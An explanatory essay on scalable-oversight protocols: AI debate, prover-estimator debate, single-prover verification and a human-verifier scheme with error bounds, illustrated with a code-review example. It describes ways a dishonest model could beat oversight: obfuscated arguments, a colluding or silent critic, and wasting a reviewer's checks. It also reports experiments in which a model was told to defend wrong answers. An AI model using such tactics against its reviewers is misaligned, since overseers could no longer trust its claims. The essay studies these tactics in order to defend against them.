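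Governatori and colleagues prove that deciding which private rules to play is NP-complete, even though calculating what a given set of rules establishes is easy. No known method solves every large case of an NP-complete problem quickly.

NP-completeness doesn't protect the reviewer, because it describes only the worst case. A model may face an easy case, where it obviously shouldn't mention the single pass. A model with 20 private rules could also try every selection, since there are only about a million. It can do damage without finding a winning selection every time. The honest participant faces the same problem, so the difficulty gives it no advantage over a dishonest one. Cryptographers need problems that are hard in almost every randomly chosen case, which NP-completeness doesn't guarantee.

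### The 2018 theorem about debate

Irving and colleagues supported their proposal for debate with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Suppose the judge is limited to polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can verify answers to problems in NP by checking a written proof. The same judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by watching two perfect debaters. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long. A typical example is deciding who wins a game with a limited number of moves, which the judge can do after seeing one line of play between two perfect players.

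A single prover can do as much, by the theorem IP = PSPACE, but the theorem applies to problems with an exact mathematical definition. Oversight often depends on human judgement, which researchers model as an *oracle*, something that answers questions but that nobody can look inside. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that IP = PSPACE fails when computations can consult an oracle. The theorem about debate still holds, which is the formal argument for adding a second model.

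The 2018 theorem limits only the judge's work. It assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. An honest debater might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which no real model can do.

### Obfuscated arguments

A debater with limited computing power may know that a claim is false but be unable to find the mistake in the argument for it. Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it arose in experiments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with prime numbers.

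Suppose x is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that x is not prime, but no known method can find its factors efficiently on an ordinary computer. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime. It divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The opponent knows that this is false for at least one range but can't tell which. Whichever range the opponent picks, the dishonest debater divides it into ten smaller ranges and repeats the claim.

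If each round has q subclaims, only one of which is false, and the opponent can only guess, the opponent will find the mistake after d rounds in about one of every q^d debates. With ten subclaims and three rounds, that is one debate in a thousand.

In this example, refuting the lie is harder than telling it, even though both debaters know it is a lie. A model could do something similar in a code review by splitting the claim "no file name gets out of the documents folder" into claims about thousands of groups of names. The critic might suspect from the structure of the code that one group is dangerous, but be no better than the reviewer at finding it.

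### Doubly-efficient debate

In the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoid obfuscation by requiring the complete argument in advance. Their example is a legal contract written by a model. A misplaced comma can cost millions, but having experts read a whole contract for every training example would be far too expensive. In *doubly-efficient debate*, one model writes out its reasoning in steps that a person could check, and the other looks for a wrong step. A person needs to judge only a small, fixed number of steps, however long the argument is.

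The theorem also shows that the honest model can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If human judgements are consistent, the honest model always wins. If they vary at random, it wins more often than not, and taking the majority result of repeated debates makes it more likely to win.

This guarantee covers only one dishonest model. If the claim is false, the judge relies on an honest critic to point to the wrong step. If the critic colludes with the first model or stays silent, the judge has no step to check. This matters most after training, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose trusting the first model's output at that stage unless the second objects, without involving a person.

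Writing out the complete argument is also a heavy requirement. For software, the documentation would need to answer every plausible criticism in advance. The model that wrote the download feature would have to document how the other company's server rewrites file names, which nobody in the review knows.

### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol goes back to breaking claims into subclaims, but no longer requires anyone to find the false one. It has two roles. Alice, the prover, defends an answer. Bob, the estimator, assigns probabilities. A debate runs as follows:

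1. Alice gives an answer, and Bob estimates the probability that the claim in question is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob estimates the probabilities of the subclaims. If these are inconsistent with his earlier estimate in the direction Alice predicted, she earns a reward.
4. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
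5. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces Bob's new estimates.

Suppose Alice presents ten subclaims, and neither she nor Bob can tell which one is false. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, he will be off by about one point. Alice's reward depends on the size of his errors, so she earns very little.

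The theorem compares what Alice can earn by telling the truth and by lying. Let d be the depth of the debate and ρ a measure of how sensitive the claim is to errors in its subclaims. If Alice is honest and able to answer every subclaim, she can expect at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. If she sometimes gives wrong answers, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average reward to

(share of answers that are right) × 1/ρ^(d+1) + η,

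where η is a small error that Bob can reduce by doing more work. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. Bob's work also grows in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is already about a billion for ten subclaims, so q has to stay small.

#### Stable and unstable arguments

The first bound holds only if Alice's argument is *stable*, meaning that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that works according to two thirds of the published studies. One sixth of all the studies would have to be overturned to eliminate the majority, and ρ is only 4 no matter how many studies there are.

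By contrast, if Alice divides "no security flaw" into ten subclaims, one for each part of the code, a flaw in any part makes the whole claim false. ρ is therefore 10, the highest possible value for ten subclaims, and the protocol has no advantage over guessing which part to examine. Alice could make her argument more stable with overlapping tests, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on any one of them. For mathematical subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest proofs that a computer can check.

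Stability matters only for completeness. If Alice's argument is unstable, Bob can still defeat a false claim, but he may defeat a true one too. This suits the reviewer, who would rather block a safe change than merge a dangerous one. The first version of the theorem relied on a faulty definition of stability. Three researchers found the error and later joined as authors, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

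The guarantee covers only Alice's average reward over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular code change. The proof constructs Bob's strategy with a procedure that needs the true answers, so it shows that a good strategy exists but not that training will find it. UK AISI is uncertain whether ordinary training would reach the right equilibrium in a realistic time. One test it proposes is to train Bob further while keeping Alice fixed. A sharp fall in her reward would mean that training had stopped too early.

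### Protocols with a single prover

All these versions of debate need a second model that is willing and able to oppose the first. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) ask what a verifier can do with only one model. They cite a proof that no efficient method can verify every computation that consults an oracle. For example, if the result depends on each of a thousand unpredictable human judgements, the verifier has to check them all.

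They therefore look for computations with more favourable properties. One such property is *robustness*, which means that the result stays the same even if a small share ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. For these computations, one of their protocols works like this:

1. The prover carries out the computation and records every question to the oracle with its answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of this record, after which it can't change the record undetected.
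3. It proves that the record leads to the claimed result.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and puts those questions to the oracle.

If ε is 5%, the verifier checks 40 entries. A record with more than 5% wrong answers would pass with probability at most 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, and repeating the protocol lowers this risk. The fingerprint is secure only against provers with realistic computing power. Chen and colleagues also describe slower protocols that withstand a prover with unlimited power.

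Another favourable case is an oracle that behaves like a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so comparing them at one random point will almost certainly reveal a difference. A single question to the oracle is then enough. Chen and colleagues note that one can convert any database into this form.

It seems reasonable to expect robustness when people supply the answers, since they make mistakes anyway. A developer can increase it by rephrasing questions or asking several people. But a finding of "no security flaw" isn't robust if it depends on a thousand separate judgements and one wrong judgement can hide a flaw. Chen and colleagues have not yet tested their protocols in practice. They also assume the verifier has a description of the whole computation, and leave open what to do when nobody knows how to perform the task.

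### A person as the verifier

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed a way for one person to question one model, with a guarantee that holds no matter how the model answers. They treat the person as a verifier who can make mistakes, whereas in the protocols for debate and for a single prover, human judgement defines the right answer.

The claim stays fixed throughout. In each round, the person chooses a question, the model answers, and the person runs a check. If a check fails, she rejects the claim immediately. She accepts it once enough checks have passed, and rejects it if the rounds run out first.

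Only an *evidence check* counts towards acceptance, meaning a check that a false claim has a known chance of failing, whatever the model says. In the main example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser first lists every requirement, for example that two sessions with the same speaker don't overlap. She then draws requirements at random and compares the relevant entries with her own records. If a speaker called Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, a correctly performed check of those two sessions will fail whatever the model says.

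If there are J requirements and at least one is violated, a random draw finds a violation with probability at least 1/J. A false claim therefore passes a correct check with probability at most q = 1 − 1/J. If the person carries out each check correctly with probability at least c, the *false-pass bound* becomes

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

#### Why the threshold is 1/δ

The person keeps a running value M, which starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄, and a failed check sets it to 0. She accepts the claim when M reaches 1/δ. If she wants at most a 5% risk of accepting a false claim, the threshold is 20.

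To see why this works, suppose the claim is false. The next check passes with probability at most q̄, which raises M to M/q̄. Otherwise M falls to 0. The expected value after the check is therefore at most

q̄ × M/q̄ = M.

The model is like a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays games that are at best fair. On average, she ends with at most a dollar, so her chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most one in 20. This is true even if she changes her strategy after every game. Likewise, the bound holds however the model adapts its answers, even if the rounds aren't independent. M is not the probability that the claim is true, so a value of 20 doesn't mean that the claim is 95% likely.

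A true claim can be rejected if the model answers badly or the person makes a mistake. If the model answers adequately with probability at least a in each round, and the person requires K passes, the person accepts the claim with probability at least (a × c)^K. More checks give better protection against false claims but also more opportunities to reject a true one.

### Ten places that open files

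Suppose a search of the code finds ten places that open customers' files. The model claims that all ten first check that the final path is inside the documents folder. The reviewer writes down the list before the conversation starts. In each round, she picks one place at random, asks the model for the lines that make the check, and compares them with the code. She does this correctly 95% of the time, and she wants δ to be 0.05.

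If one of the ten places lacks the check, a draw finds it with probability 1/10, so q is 0.9. Her mistakes raise the false-pass bound to

q̄ = 1 − 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.905.

Each pass multiplies M by about 1.105. After 30 passes, M is 19.98, just short of the threshold, so she needs 31. If the claim is true and the model answers perfectly, the guaranteed chance that she accepts it is only

0.95³¹ ≈ 0.20.

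This is a minimum because it assumes every mistake leads her to reject a true claim. If half of her mistakes did no harm, she would accept the claim about 46% of the time. Still, a guarantee of only a one-in-five chance of approving good code isn't much use, and the guarantee depends heavily on her accuracy.

| Checks she carries out correctly | False-pass bound | Passes needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
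|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.905 | 31 | 0.20 |
| 99% | 0.901 | 29 | 0.75 |
| 99.9% | 0.9001 | 29 | 0.97 |

She could do better by inspecting each of the ten places once. If one lacks the check, she misses it only if she makes a mistake there, so the risk of accepting a false claim is still at most 5%. The guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, with a third of the work.

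If a single violation makes the claim false, the reviewer needs about 3J random draws for δ = 0.05, so checking all J items once is quicker however long the list is. Zhang and colleagues give an example with 100 requirements and a person who is right 90% of the time. She would need 332 passes, or 1,663 if she drew at random in only a fifth of the rounds and otherwise followed up on the model's answers.

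Random checks are valuable when each one has a large chance of exposing a false claim. Suppose a model multiplies two large tables of numbers, A and B, and claims that the result is C. Freivalds' check (1977) multiplies both sides of AB = C by a random list of zeros and ones and compares the results, which takes much less work than multiplying the tables. If C is wrong, the check exposes it at least half of the time. The chance that a wrong C passes five checks with separate random lists is at most 1 in 32.

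Zhang and colleagues compare this method with direct multiplication by a person using the same total effort. Five Freivalds checks meet the targets of δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.10. Direct multiplication misses the δ target, since a person who makes a mistake 6% of the time could accept a wrong result just as often. But they assumed how demanding each task is, and direct multiplication would meet both targets if it were half as demanding as they assumed.

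### Simulations with two models

Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which a weaker model took the person's place. A prover model answered a multiple-choice question and listed claims supporting its answer. The verifier model could accept, reject or challenge the weakest part. The table shows how often the verifier accepted the prover's first answer unchanged.

| Prover / verifier | Questions | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
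|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

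On the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, acceptance was a useful sign that an answer was right for the first two pairs. On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as readily as right ones, and only 24 of the 158 answers it accepted unchanged were right.

In another test on GPQA Diamond, the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer. Haiku accepted 6.1% of these answers, and 9.1% when Sonnet also knew that its verifier was a smaller model. The difference could be due to chance. Both rates are low, but the test covered only two ways of lying, whereas the theorem covers all of them.

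The simulations don't test the theorem, because the verifier made no evidence checks with a known chance of exposing an error and kept no running value M. No people took part, so nobody yet knows how reliably a person would carry out such checks.

### What type of dialogue this is

In Walton and Krabbe's terms, the exchange that Zhang and colleagues call deliberation is closer to persuasion, because the model has made a claim and the reviewer doubts it. It isn't deliberation in their sense because the participants aren't deciding what to do. The model bears the burden of persuasion throughout, and δ sets the standard of proof. The reviewer has no thesis of her own, so if she runs out of rounds, she can reject the claim without committing herself to the view that there is a flaw.

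The exchange also resembles an examination. But Aristotle's Questioner takes every premise from the Answerer, so an impostor with consistent answers can pass. The reviewer instead compares the model's answers with records that the model doesn't control, so a model can't pass on consistency alone.

Only passed checks count here, unlike in ordinary persuasion, where a good speech can win the listener over. A model therefore gains nothing directly by shifting from informing the reviewer to arguing for its change. It can still waste her rounds with long clarifications or give accurate answers in a form that is hard to check. Her 95% accuracy must hold even then, and an average from earlier reviews with honest models wouldn't establish that.

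### Tasks with suitable checks

Few tasks allow a check with a known chance of exposing a false claim. Mathematical proofs in a formal language are the best case, because a proof assistant, a program that checks every step, rejects any invalid proof. Someone must still confirm that the formal theorem means the same as the original claim. Schedules, accounts and reference lists also allow such a check if the reviewer has reliable records to compare them with.

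Weakening a claim can make it much easier to check. Suppose a model has matched a million invoices to payments. To verify that every match is right, a reviewer would have to check them all. But suppose she only needs to know that at least 95% are right. If that claim is false, each random check has more than a 5% chance of finding a wrong match, so 59 random checks that find no errors are enough for δ = 0.05, whether there are a million invoices or a billion.

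An attacker needs only one flaw, so a security reviewer can't settle for 95%. Zhang and colleagues explicitly exclude claims about how a program behaves on every input. Random testing is unlikely to try the name "....//", because it is one of about 735 billion six-character names made from the 95 printable characters on a standard keyboard. Contested value judgements are also unsuitable, and so are questions whose evidence is unavailable, such as what the other company's server does.

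The reviewer can still replace part of "no security flaw" with claims she can check. One is that all ten places that open files check the final path. Another, backed by a formal proof, is that the path check never lets a name outside the folder through. Both depend on the search having found every such place, so she should run it herself instead of taking the list from the model.
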